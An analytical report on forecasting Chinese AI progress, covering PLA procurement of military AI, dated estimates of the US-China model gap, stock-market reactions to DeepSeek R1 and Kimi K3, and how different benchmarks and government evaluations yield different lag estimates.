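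A reader of the policy could have foreseen that some private company would eventually sell the PLA a major system, but not that it would be Tengden or a drone. Tender notices may not have helped much either. Tengden won six AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024, but McFaul and colleagues do not trace the sale of the TB-001 drone to any of them. The flights confirm that the drone is in service, but they do not show how much it can do without a pilot or how many the Rocket Force has.

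In October 2021, Fedasiuk and colleagues also forecast that the navy would probably expand its network of autonomous surface and undersea vehicles over the next five to ten years. Four years later, underwater drones appeared in a military parade in Beijing alongside unmanned ground vehicles and autonomous combat aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. This fits the forecast, which was not difficult to make because the PLA had already shown a large underwater drone at its 2019 parade. Parades also reveal little about how many vehicles are in service.

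The table sets out how far each piece of evidence goes.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT paper, June 2024 | An experiment | Whether any unit used it |
| Requests for DeepSeek models, by December 2024 | A wish to buy | Whether anyone supplied them |
| iFlytek Digital's contract for speech translation, 2023–2024 | A purchase | Whether the system works well |
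| Norinco's vehicle, February 2025 | A product on display | Whether the PLA bought it |
| TB-001 flights near Japan and Taiwan | A system in use | Numbers and degree of autonomy |

### What Chinese specialists saw as obstacles

Tender notices describe what a unit hopes to get, so they contain little about failure. The journal articles Bresnick reviewed help fill this gap. PLA authors wrote 20 of the 59 that discussed obstacles, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. Most of the specialists thought the United States was ahead in military AI.

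Their most basic complaint was about data. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military still kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitised it. Others pointed out that China had not fought a war in over four decades, so its AI systems had to learn from exercises that might not resemble real combat. Several doubted that commanders would trust a system that could not explain its recommendations. They also worried about poor sensors, weak testing and attacks on networks.

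Such criticism is somewhat credible because its authors had reasons to avoid it. Bresnick warns that self-censorship may have softened the articles and that the state may have removed whole publications. He therefore also counted recommendations as signs of weakness, which could exaggerate the PLA's problems. Some authors also stood to gain from describing a problem. For example, the vice-chairman of a sensor industry alliance complained about the quality of Chinese sensors, then called for government funding for companies that develop sensor materials.

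Lee reached a similar view of the PLA in 2023 in *Overtaking on the Curve*, reporting that most Chinese analysts and many foreign ones thought the PLA was still far from revolutionary uses of AI. An analyst who read only tender notices might easily have concluded that it was close to them.

### What the notices leave out

Secret purchases are the largest omission. About a quarter of the records that Fedasiuk and colleagues collected were labeled "confidential" or "secret", and the most secret projects presumably never appeared. All three procurement studies acknowledge this.

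Notices can also mislead readers about what the military receives. Costello, of the business-data company WireScreen, studied how the PLA buys advanced chips and found that the records often concealed American AI chips by describing the Chinese servers containing them as "domestic". A reader who took those notices literally would have overestimated China's progress in making its own hardware. WireScreen also reports failed tenders and shortages among suppliers, so some requests led to no purchase.

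The scale of the purchases in the notices also matters. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* drew on PLA procurement documents in the debate over restricting chip sales. Nvidia responded to similar evidence, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls*, by saying that advanced AI systems usually need at least 100,000 chips, far more than such documents show. The company is right that a few purchases cannot show that the PLA can train a leading model, though it wants to sell chips to China, and a military can do a lot with smaller systems.

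Outsiders are also losing access to the evidence. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, and their paper does not cite individual documents because of their sensitivity. Other researchers therefore cannot easily check the translations or look for requests that contradict the findings. If units publish fewer notices, analysts may not be able to tell whether the PLA is buying less or concealing more of its purchases.

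Analysts of military tenders and contracts can easily mistake the PLA's ambition for ability. CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* quotes McFaul as calling the "sheer ambition" in the award notices surprising. Fedasiuk and colleagues went further and treated a contract award as a sign of capability, assuming that the buyer had received what it ordered. Probasco and colleagues are more careful, and write that they have no information on how well the requested systems perform or whether the PLA adopted them.

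A pattern across thousands of procurement notices can still be informative, even if many individual notices are exaggerated or lead nowhere. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* calls procurement documents "unusually direct evidence" of what the PLA's investments look like in practice. The interest in undersea warfare supports this view. It appears in the contracts of 2020, the requests of 2023 and 2024, and journal articles by people who had no part in the purchases, and is very unlikely to appear in all three by chance.

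But a larger sample cannot make up for documents that the PLA never publishes. In 2020 only 4 per cent of the AI contracts concerned command and control, so a ranking of the military's priorities by number of contracts would have put it near the bottom. Chinese strategists wrote about it constantly, but Fedasiuk and colleagues wrote that the data did not show it to be a priority, and suspected that the important projects were secret. By 2023 and 2024, PLA units were openly asking for AI to help commanders at every level make decisions.

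## Dated forecasts and the market's reaction

Papers, released models and chip counts show what an analyst could have worked out before R1 and K3. Executives, researchers and officials also left a dated record of their beliefs by repeatedly giving numerical estimates of China's position. Most were estimates of how far behind China was at the time, but readers often took them as forecasts.

### Estimates before R1

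On 2 June 2023, Foreign Affairs published *The Illusion of China’s AI Prowess*, in which Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote that China trailed in language models by "years, not months". Chinese researchers had told them the gap was at least two or three years. The article was a response to American executives who warned that US regulation would help China move ahead.

They were right that Chinese models were much weaker. In May 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored more than 1,300 on Arena and the best Chinese model scored less than 1,000, as Fortune (2026) reported from Stanford's AI Index. On Arena's scale, a 300-point lead means people should prefer the stronger model's answer about 85 per cent of the time. But Chinese developers caught up sooner than "years" suggests. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B reached GPT-4's level on the ECI a year and five days after the article appeared. By Epoch AI's measure, the backward-looking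 lag has not exceeded 14 months since 2023.

In early 2024 Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, said that China was at least two years behind in generative AI. Shao (2024), in *A trip to Shanghai’s AI mega-conference*, agreed with Tsai after seeing the exhibits that July, when one image program drew a baby with bright fuchsia skin. Tsai's estimate was too long by most of a year, and it looked worse in September 2024, when Alibaba itself matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model only three months old. Since the chairman of a leading developer could be this wrong, outsiders had little reason to trust an estimate just because it came from an insider.

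Shao also predicted that the United States would keep its lead, and so far it has. The article named Moonshot AI among four "hyped" Chinese start-ups but did not mention DeepSeek, which had released V2 two months earlier.

OpenAI made a much more accurate estimate in private. Katrina Mulligan, who works on its ties with military and intelligence officials, said at a conference in June 2025 that her team had briefed senior US officials before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The team told them that the company was four to six months ahead of its competitors. R1 appeared about five months later, according to The Washington Times (2025). Mulligan said OpenAI had not expected a Chinese laboratory to be the first to catch up.

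OpenAI was therefore correct about the timing, though not about the country. But nobody outside those meetings could have used the estimate, and the only public account of it was published after R1's release.

### Estimates between R1 and K3

On 8 May 2025 the security company Recorded Future estimated in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones. This overlaps with the lag on the ECI that day, which was about five to eight months. Recorded Future also said the lag was shortening, which the ECI does not support. Chinese developers took a little over four months to match o1-preview, but an average of just over six months to match the eight record-setting American models from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.3 Codex.

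David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said in June 2026 that the American lead was six to nine months (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). This was a good estimate, since the best Chinese model that month, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, was six to seven months behind on the ECI. Three weeks later, K3 cut the lag to about five months. Sacks had made his estimate when the lag was long, so anyone who treated his figure as fixed was bound to be surprised.

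The same Axios article quoted two people with opposite expectations. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, said that China lacked the advanced chips and data needed for a competitive frontier model. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, thought that Chinese developers might well have very good models they had not released. Stamos looks more accurate in hindsight, but he only raised a possibility and didn't specify a date or level of capability.

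After K3's release, some estimates erred in the other direction. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that by 20 July analysts were speaking of a gap of "weeks". The ECI, however, still put K3 about five months behind.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. On the day Kimi K3 came out, Gordon (2026) wrote in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. Gordon did not name the analysts, so their forecasts cannot be checked. They may simply have assumed that Chinese models would trail American ones by the usual lag. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the American think tank IAPS, cites an estimate of seven months, which would put a Chinese equivalent of Fable in January 2027.

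K3 did not clearly prove these analysts wrong, because Moonshot conceded that the model trailed Fable 5. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, probably did prove them wrong, because it passed Fable on the Artificial Analysis index at least two months earlier than they had expected. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot released the model on 23 October 2026 and that it scored 55 on the index, ahead of the updated Fable 5.1 at 53.

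Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a narrower estimate on 5 May 2026. Asked about the company's Mythos model, which had found tens of thousands of security flaws in software, he guessed that Chinese models were "maybe six to 12 months behind". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question*, reported that Amodei also treated this gap as roughly the time companies had to fix the flaws.

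Amodei's estimate concerned dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* compared it with K3, which came out ten weeks later, as a sign of how quickly an American lead could shrink, but K3's strengths were in coding and general work. In *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Shen (2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2 per cent in tests of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent.

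K3.1 Pro came much closer. Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found in December that the model matched Mythos 5 at attacking simulated company networks. Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro six and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the gap fell within Amodei's range, near its short end. However, the test was small. On one network, K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two.

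### Forecasts with a deadline

Forecasts that name an event and a date are rarer. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, makes about ten a year and grades them the next autumn. In October 2024, three months before R1's release, it predicted that an open-source alternative would surpass OpenAI's o1 across a range of reasoning benchmarks. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), which lists all the grades, counts the prediction as a hit because of R1.

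R1's lead over o1 was narrow. R1 scored 97.3 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and o1 scored 96.4, a difference of four or five problems. R1's lead was even smaller on two other benchmarks, and o1 remained ahead on some tests. The prediction gave the level of performance and a one-year period but did not mention China or DeepSeek.

In October 2025 the same publication predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American labs on a major leaderboard. It graded this prediction a hit too, because K3 reached first place on Arena's web development ranking. But before the grading, State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* had set a stricter standard that required broad capability and excluded a "narrow subtask win". By that standard the prediction failed, or at best deserved a partial grade.

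Since 2018 the State of AI Report has graded 69 predictions and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Because about half of its predictions come true, two hits on Chinese models don't prove special insight. Its misses include a 2018 prediction that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war within a year. After the export controls of 2022, that prediction looks right about the direction of events but wrong about the timing.

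Asked at the Beijing summit in January 2026, Justin Lin of Alibaba said there was a less than 20 per cent chance that a Chinese company would surpass OpenAI or Anthropic in the next three to five years. Liu, in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, quotes him as adding that "20 percent is already very optimistic". The Decoder reported that at the same meeting Tang Jie of Zhipu AI warned that the gap might be widening, while Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, thought three to five years was a realistic time for China to catch up.

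The speakers may have had a motive to sound pessimistic. One analyst suggested they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy powerful American chips, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026). Lin's number could still have been his honest view.

Lin's forecast will be hard to score even after the deadline. A common method squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 20 per cent scores 0.04 if no Chinese company surpasses its rivals and 0.64 if one does. But events with a 20 per cent chance do sometimes happen, so we cannot judge from a single outcome whether Lin's estimate was sound.

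The word "surpass" is a bigger problem. On a loose reading, a Chinese company had surpassed OpenAI nine months after Lin spoke, because in October 2026 K3.1 Pro scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though lower than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. By 4 December the top closed models were 11 to 12 points ahead of K3.1 Pro on the same index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Recorded Future had predicted in May 2025 that Chinese models might lead at times but that China was unlikely to "sustainably" surpass the United States by 2030.

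| Date | Forecaster | Statement | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Toner and colleagues | China is years behind, not months | Present lag | Too long |
| Early 2024 | Joe Tsai | At least two years behind | Present lag | Too long |
| July 2024 | Shao | The United States will keep its lead | Forecast, no deadline | Correct so far |
| Before September 2024 | OpenAI | Four to six months ahead of competitors | Present lead | Right timing, unexpected country |
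| October 2024 | State of AI Report | An open model will surpass o1 within a year | Forecast | Narrow hit |
| May 2025 | Recorded Future | Three to six months behind | Present lag | Roughly right |
| May 2025 | Recorded Future | China unlikely to surpass the United States sustainably by 2030 | Forecast | Unresolved |
| October 2025 | State of AI Report | A Chinese laboratory will top a major leaderboard within a year | Forecast | Graded a hit, on one task |
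| January 2026 | Justin Lin | Below 20 per cent chance of surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic in three to five years | Forecast | Unresolved until 2029–2031 |
| January 2026 | Yao Shunyu | China could catch up in three to five years | Forecast | Unresolved |
| May 2026 | Dario Amodei | Six to 12 months behind in dangerous cyber capabilities | Present lag, used as a deadline | Right, near the short end |
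| June 2026 | David Sacks | Six to nine months behind | Present lag | Right that month |
| Before K3 | Unnamed analysts | No Chinese model at Fable's level until early 2027 | Forecast, reported afterwards | Too late on one index |

The table's largest overestimates of the lag came before R1. From 2025 the estimates were mostly good, and the surprise at K3 came more from how people used the estimates than from errors in them.

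### Early notices of DeepSeek

Some people outside China were praising DeepSeek months before it released R1. In an opinion piece for Institutional Investor, the consultant Angelo Calvello collected several examples to argue that the release "should not have caught anybody off guard". A Reddit user wrote in June 2024 that DeepSeek was "one of the best OSS [open-source software] coding models available". Around the same time, Andrew Carr, the chief scientist of an American animation start-up, told the Financial Times that DeepSeek's model had a "very unique" design that let it perform about as well as American models at a lower cost.

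Catherine Thorbecke of Bloomberg gave the most complete notice in mid-2024. She wrote that the hedge fund High-Flyer had "quietly released" a coding model that impressed much of the global technology community. She also reported the developers' claim that it beat competitors on common benchmarks for a fraction of the cost, despite American limits on chips. Seven months later, investors reacted to the same combination of low cost, high scores and restricted chips as if it were new.

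These notices identified DeepSeek and its main strength, but they described models it had already released. None of them predicted that it would match OpenAI's reasoning model, or when. Calvello also quotes a 2024 blog post that called DeepSeek a "game-changer" with a crucial role in AI's future, but bloggers say this about many start-ups. He selected his examples after R1's release, and without a similar search for praise of Zhipu AI or MiniMax, we cannot tell how much DeepSeek stood out.

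Chinese newspapers and magazines had noticed the company even earlier. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* mentions admiring profiles from 2023 that described DeepSeek's aim of building artificial general intelligence and its new 1,950-square-metre office. The aim was a useful clue because it set DeepSeek apart from start-ups that only wanted to sell chatbots, whereas any well-funded company can have a large office.

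### Share prices as a forecast

A share price is an implicit forecast, because investors pay for the profits they expect. Suppose a chipmaker's share is worth $100 if no cheap AI model appears and $80 if one does. If investors think there is a 25 per cent chance of such a model, they will pay $95, and the price will fall by 16 per cent when the model appears. If they think the chance is 75 per cent, they will pay $85, and the price will fall by only 6 per cent. A large fall can therefore mean that the news was very unexpected, that it mattered a great deal for profits, or both.

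In *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026), Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared prices around the two releases by measuring the change in closing price from the first day of each period to the last.

| | R1: 24–27 January 2025 | K3: 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
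| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | Not yet listed | −35.1% |

The American market as a whole fell by the same amount both times, but different companies suffered. After R1, investors sold chipmakers because DeepSeek's low reported costs suggested that AI companies would need fewer chips. K3 was neither cheap to use nor presented as cheap to train. It mainly hurt Zhipu AI and MiniMax, whose models competed with it directly. Before K3, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the highest-scoring open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index.

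Zhipu's fall suggests that its investors, like many analysts before R1, had expected Chinese progress but picked the wrong company. Trade trackers had forecast K3 for that quarter, but investors had evidently underestimated how good it would be. Larger companies that also develop models, such as Alibaba and Tencent, hardly fell. Taboga attributes this to their other sources of income, such as cloud services and existing customers.

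The reaction to K3 was also faster, with prices moving at once. DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January 2025, when American markets were closed for a holiday, and they then traded for four days before most of the reaction came. Because 25 and 26 January were a weekend, the January column covers only one trading day, Monday the 27th, when Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value.

The delay suggests that investors were not paying attention to DeepSeek. The training cost of under $6 million had been public since the V3 report a month earlier, and R1's weights, paper and prices had been public since 20 January. The new information by the 27th was evidence that many people were using DeepSeek's app, along with analyses by outsiders. By July 2026, many more investors were watching for Chinese releases.

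Investors may have sensibly waited for others to check DeepSeek's self-reported costs and scores, and the app's popularity was new information. This accounts for a delay of some days, but it does less to explain why the cost figure drew so little reaction for a month and then moved Nvidia's share price by 17 per cent in a day.

Taboga warns against treating any of these figures as the effect of the models. Both periods overlapped with earnings season. In July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip companies more broadly, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. These events could have made the falls larger or smaller. Taboga also chose the dates from market commentary about when prices had moved, so the study describes the delay after R1 but does not independently test for it.

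Investors underestimated DeepSeek before it released R1, then misjudged what its success would mean for chips. Their lower forecast for Nvidia after the release proved less accurate than the one it replaced. Nvidia's revenue in the three months to April 2026 was $82 billion, up from $44 billion a year earlier. Cheaper models led people to use AI more, and reasoning models use more computing for each task.

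### Why observers were surprised

Calvello blames American complacency. He thinks people in Silicon Valley and on Wall Street assumed that the United States had an unbeatable technical lead, that money alone would protect it, and that export controls would hold China back. Mulligan's account supports the first of these, saying that OpenAI expected a competitor to catch up within months and was wrong only in assuming that the competitor would be American. Before K3, SemiAnalysis judged that Chinese laboratories had too little compute to reach the frontier, which reflects a similar belief about chips.

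But Chinese experts made the same mistake, and national pride would not have led them to assume American superiority. Tsai put China at least two years behind the United States, and Chinese researchers gave Toner and colleagues an even longer estimate. They probably remembered how long China had taken to match GPT-3 and did not expect it to match the next generation any faster.

The language barrier only partly explains why Americans overlooked DeepSeek. The profiles from 2023 and Liang's long interview of July 2024 were in Chinese, so most Americans missed what he said about the company's aims. But DeepSeek published its papers in English, shared its work on X and put its models on international sites. Chinese readers could read all of this material, yet they rarely discussed DeepSeek before December 2024, according to Schneider and colleagues.

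The Cipher Brief article points to the priorities of American intelligence agencies, which still devote most of their resources to traditional security threats. Their analysts must also go through slow approval procedures before talking to American companies, which are often the first to understand a new method. Some Pentagon staff reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot in the autumn of 2024, yet senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said that R1 had surprised them. Perhaps nobody passed on a warning, or officials ignored one. Outsiders cannot tell, because the agencies' work is secret. In any case, R1 also surprised investors and AI companies, which have no such priorities or procedures.

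The same article argues that intelligence analysts could have started from Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, because the city offers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year to help developers pay for compute. The subsidy is easy to read as a clue in hindsight, but Alibaba is also based in Hangzhou, and an analyst following the subsidies in 2024 would have had good reason to look at Alibaba first.

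Another problem was that American companies had warned about China for years, often when they wanted something from the government. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Toner and colleagues wrote their article partly to counter such claims, and with good reason, since much of the alarm in 2023 rested on models like Wu Dao 2.0 that nobody could test. On the day of K3's release, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported Anthropic's warning that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap. Anthropic was right that they were close, but it was also asking for tighter export controls, and officials had heard many similar warnings that had not come true.

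## Tests of the released models against the frontier

Arguments about how far K3 was from the frontier multiplied once the model was public, even though anyone could then test it. Within days of the launch, some people concluded from its scores that China had caught up and others that it was about half a year behind, and each group could point to a real result.

### K3's results in July 2026

Moonshot published K3's scores on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed Sol overall, even though K3 won on more than half of the benchmarks. A count of wins doesn't reflect how large each lead or deficit was.

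The results also depend on who picked the tests. Of the 35 tests, 12 covered images, eight covered coding, and three covered reasoning and knowledge. The other 12 covered agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. scaling01 noticed that the list had no serious mathematics and nothing on very long texts, biology, chemistry or hacking. Moonshot also ran every test at K3's maximum effort setting. Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, thinks K3 typically uses many more tokens at this setting than Fable or Sol use in similar tests.

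Outside testers placed K3 anywhere from first to well below the leaders.

| Test | K3's result | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, web development | First | None |
| Vals AI index | Second | Not calculated |
| Artificial Analysis index | Third, after Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.2–1.6 |
| ECI, preliminary estimate | Between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 |
| FrontierMath | Below GPT-5.2 Pro | More than 7 |

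FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. K3 did badly on it but matched Fable 5 at the difficult task of writing efficient code for AI chips.

Even a single test can support both a favourable and an unfavourable account of a model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that K3 answered 46 per cent of its factual questions correctly, up from 33 per cent for Kimi K2.6, but that the hallucination rate had risen from 39 to 51 per cent. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, which include those it declined to answer. Out of 100 questions, K2.6 therefore gave about 26 wrong answers and K3 about 28. K3 gave many more correct answers and only slightly more wrong ones, and its hallucination rate was higher mainly because the number of questions not answered correctly fell from 67 to 54.

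### Why two indexes gave different lags

scaling01 calculated both of the lags for K3 in the same way, by finding the American models just above and just below it. On the Artificial Analysis index these were Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released 37 and 49 days before K3. On the ECI they were two OpenAI models from February and March.

The indexes disagree because they combine different tests in different ways. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index. That index's weights don't depend on how hard each benchmark is, whereas the ECI estimates difficulty from the scores. scaling01's calculation for K3 also used different tests, including chess puzzles, factual recall and FrontierMath.

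Two figures for K3's ECI give an estimate of the effect's size. Models that score high on one index usually score high on the other, so scaling01 first predicted K3's ECI from its Artificial Analysis score and got 158.3. The direct calculation gave 155.5. The 2.8-point gap equals about two and a half months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. The gap may be partly due to chance, since the prediction's margin of error included the lower score. The direct calculation also relied on some of Moonshot's own figures. Epoch AI later scored K3 at 157.3, which still left it about five months behind the frontier.

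scaling01 treats the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as a measure of general capability. That seems right, though it doesn't make the ECI the better guide for everyone. A company that wants a coding assistant has no reason to care about chess puzzles. Someone who wants to know whether Chinese developers can build whatever American ones can build should care about K3's weak mathematics.

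### CAISI on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4

The US government was testing Chinese models well before K3. In November 2025 CAISI ran Kimi K2 Thinking on eight benchmarks and found it the most capable Chinese model so far, but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. It scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5 on a general-knowledge test (89.3 per cent against 89.8) and a mathematics competition (93.1 against 91.8), but well below it on Cybench, a set of security exercises (40.0 against 73.5).

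Most of these gains were modest. Kimi K2 Thinking did no better than V3.1 on Cybench and scored only 1.4 points higher on a standard coding test. But it did much better on another cyber benchmark, scoring 50.5 per cent compared with 36.7 per cent for V3.1.

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 was more ambitious, with nine benchmarks in five fields. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Two of the nine benchmarks were held-out tests, whose questions developers can't see and so can't train for. One was ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and the other was PortBench, a test built by CAISI in which a model rewrites programs in another programming language.

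| Benchmark | Field | Held-out | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | No | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | No | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Software | Yes | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Science | No | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | No | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Yes | 79% | 63% | 46% |
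| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | No | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | No | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | No | 99% | 94% | 96% |

V4 beat Opus 4.6 in all three mathematics competitions and on FrontierScience. It lost by 14 to 17 points on the cyber test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's own report.

Those three tests make up half of the total because CAISI weights its five fields equally, cyber and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each, and PortBench is half of the software score. If all nine benchmarks counted equally, the three would make up a third, and V4 would probably look less than eight months behind. CAISI's weighting is still more sensible, because three mathematics tests on which every strong model scores over 90 per cent add little to one another. A bigger weakness is that CAISI estimated V4's cyber score, which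 is a fifth of the total, from only part of the tasks.

### How 2.7 per cent can be eight months

Also in April 2026, Stanford's AI Index put the lead of the best American model over the best Chinese one at 2.7 per cent. Rogelberg (2026) reported the finding in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*. That headline is hard to reconcile with a lag of eight months, but the 2.7 per cent and eight-month figures can both be correct.

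The 2.7 per cent is a difference between scores that Arena calculates from people's votes. If the leading model scored 1,500, a lead of 2.7 per cent would be about 40 points, which means people should prefer its answer about 56 per cent of the time. The percentage means very little, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the same votes would give a lead of only 1.6 per cent.

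The number of months that 40 points represent depends on how fast the leading score rises. GPT-4 scored a little over 1,300 in May 2023, so a score of 1,500 in March 2026 would mean a rise of about six points a month. At that rate, 40 points take almost seven months. This estimate is rough, but it removes most of the apparent conflict with CAISI's figure.

Percentages on ordinary tests can also mislead because scores bunch together near the top. CAISI fits its overall scale with the same kind of formula as the ECI, but without a separate slope for each benchmark. Every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing). GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 has 800, which gives GPT-5.5 about 12.5 times the odds on any given task. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve 93 per cent of the time a task that V4 solves half the time, and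 99.7 per cent of the time an easier task that V4 solves 96 per cent of the time. The same difference in capability appears as a gap of 43 percentage points on the harder task and under four on the easier one.

Percentage estimates of the gap can also change quickly. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the news company, put the gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The drop from May to June was largely due to Zhipu AI's release of GLM-5.2.

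Even on a well-made scale, points don't convert into months at a fixed rate. Since January 2026, open-weight models have lagged the frontier by an average of four months and eight ECI points, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about eight points apart, but OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart. A Mozilla report also put the lag of Chinese open-weight models at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

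### Public and private questions

DeepSeek V4 did worst on the questions its developer was least likely to have seen, which raises the suspicion that Chinese companies train for the tests. One way to check is to count the months between the first closed model to reach a given score on a benchmark, say 40 per cent, and the first open-weight model to reach it. Doing this for many scores on nine public and eight private benchmarks gives about 110 measurements. In the spring of 2026, open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind closed models on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Leaving out open models from countries other than China barely changes the results since mid-2024.

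Training for tests is the most likely reason, and it can happen without cheating. Questions from public benchmarks circulate on the internet and can slip into training data, and a developer who checks every new version against the same benchmarks will end up keeping the changes that raise those scores. American companies do this too, but they have more paying customers to learn from and perhaps less need for high benchmark scores to get noticed. If so, open-weight models may be further behind in ordinary work than even the private tests suggest, though nobody has measured that.

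Some of the difference has more innocent causes. People who run private tests often use an outside host for Chinese models, to keep their questions away from the developer, and a badly configured host can lower the score. Testers also try more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to reach a given score early by luck. OpenAI has also had access to problems from FrontierMath, a private benchmark, which could have helped its models and made the others look further behind.

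The two groups of benchmarks also cover different subjects, with most of the abstract reasoning on the private side. CAISI's two software tests partly avoid this problem. DeepSeek V4 was seven points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 34 points behind on the private one. The private test was harder for every model, which would widen the gap somewhat, but GPT-5.5 scored only three points lower on it than on the public test, while V4 scored 30 points lower. V4's larger drop is difficult to explain without some training towards the public test.

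### Cyber tests

Governments watch cyber capabilities most closely because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AISI, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, which was then the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks.

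The evaluation included 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a beginner with some technical background to those that need an expert. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best American models of four months earlier. V4 did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other part was a 32-step sequence on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released seven months before V4 and which was not among the leaders in cyber even then. The lag was therefore longer than on the short tasks. AISI gives this result less weight because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

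DeepSeek V4 has at least four published estimates of its lag behind the frontier: two months by its developer's benchmarks, five on the short cyber tasks, more than seven on the simulated network, and eight overall according to CAISI. These estimates could differ even if none of the testers made a mistake.

The British figure is also backward-looking, because GLM-5.2 matched American models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability the institute had seen. The institute cautioned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

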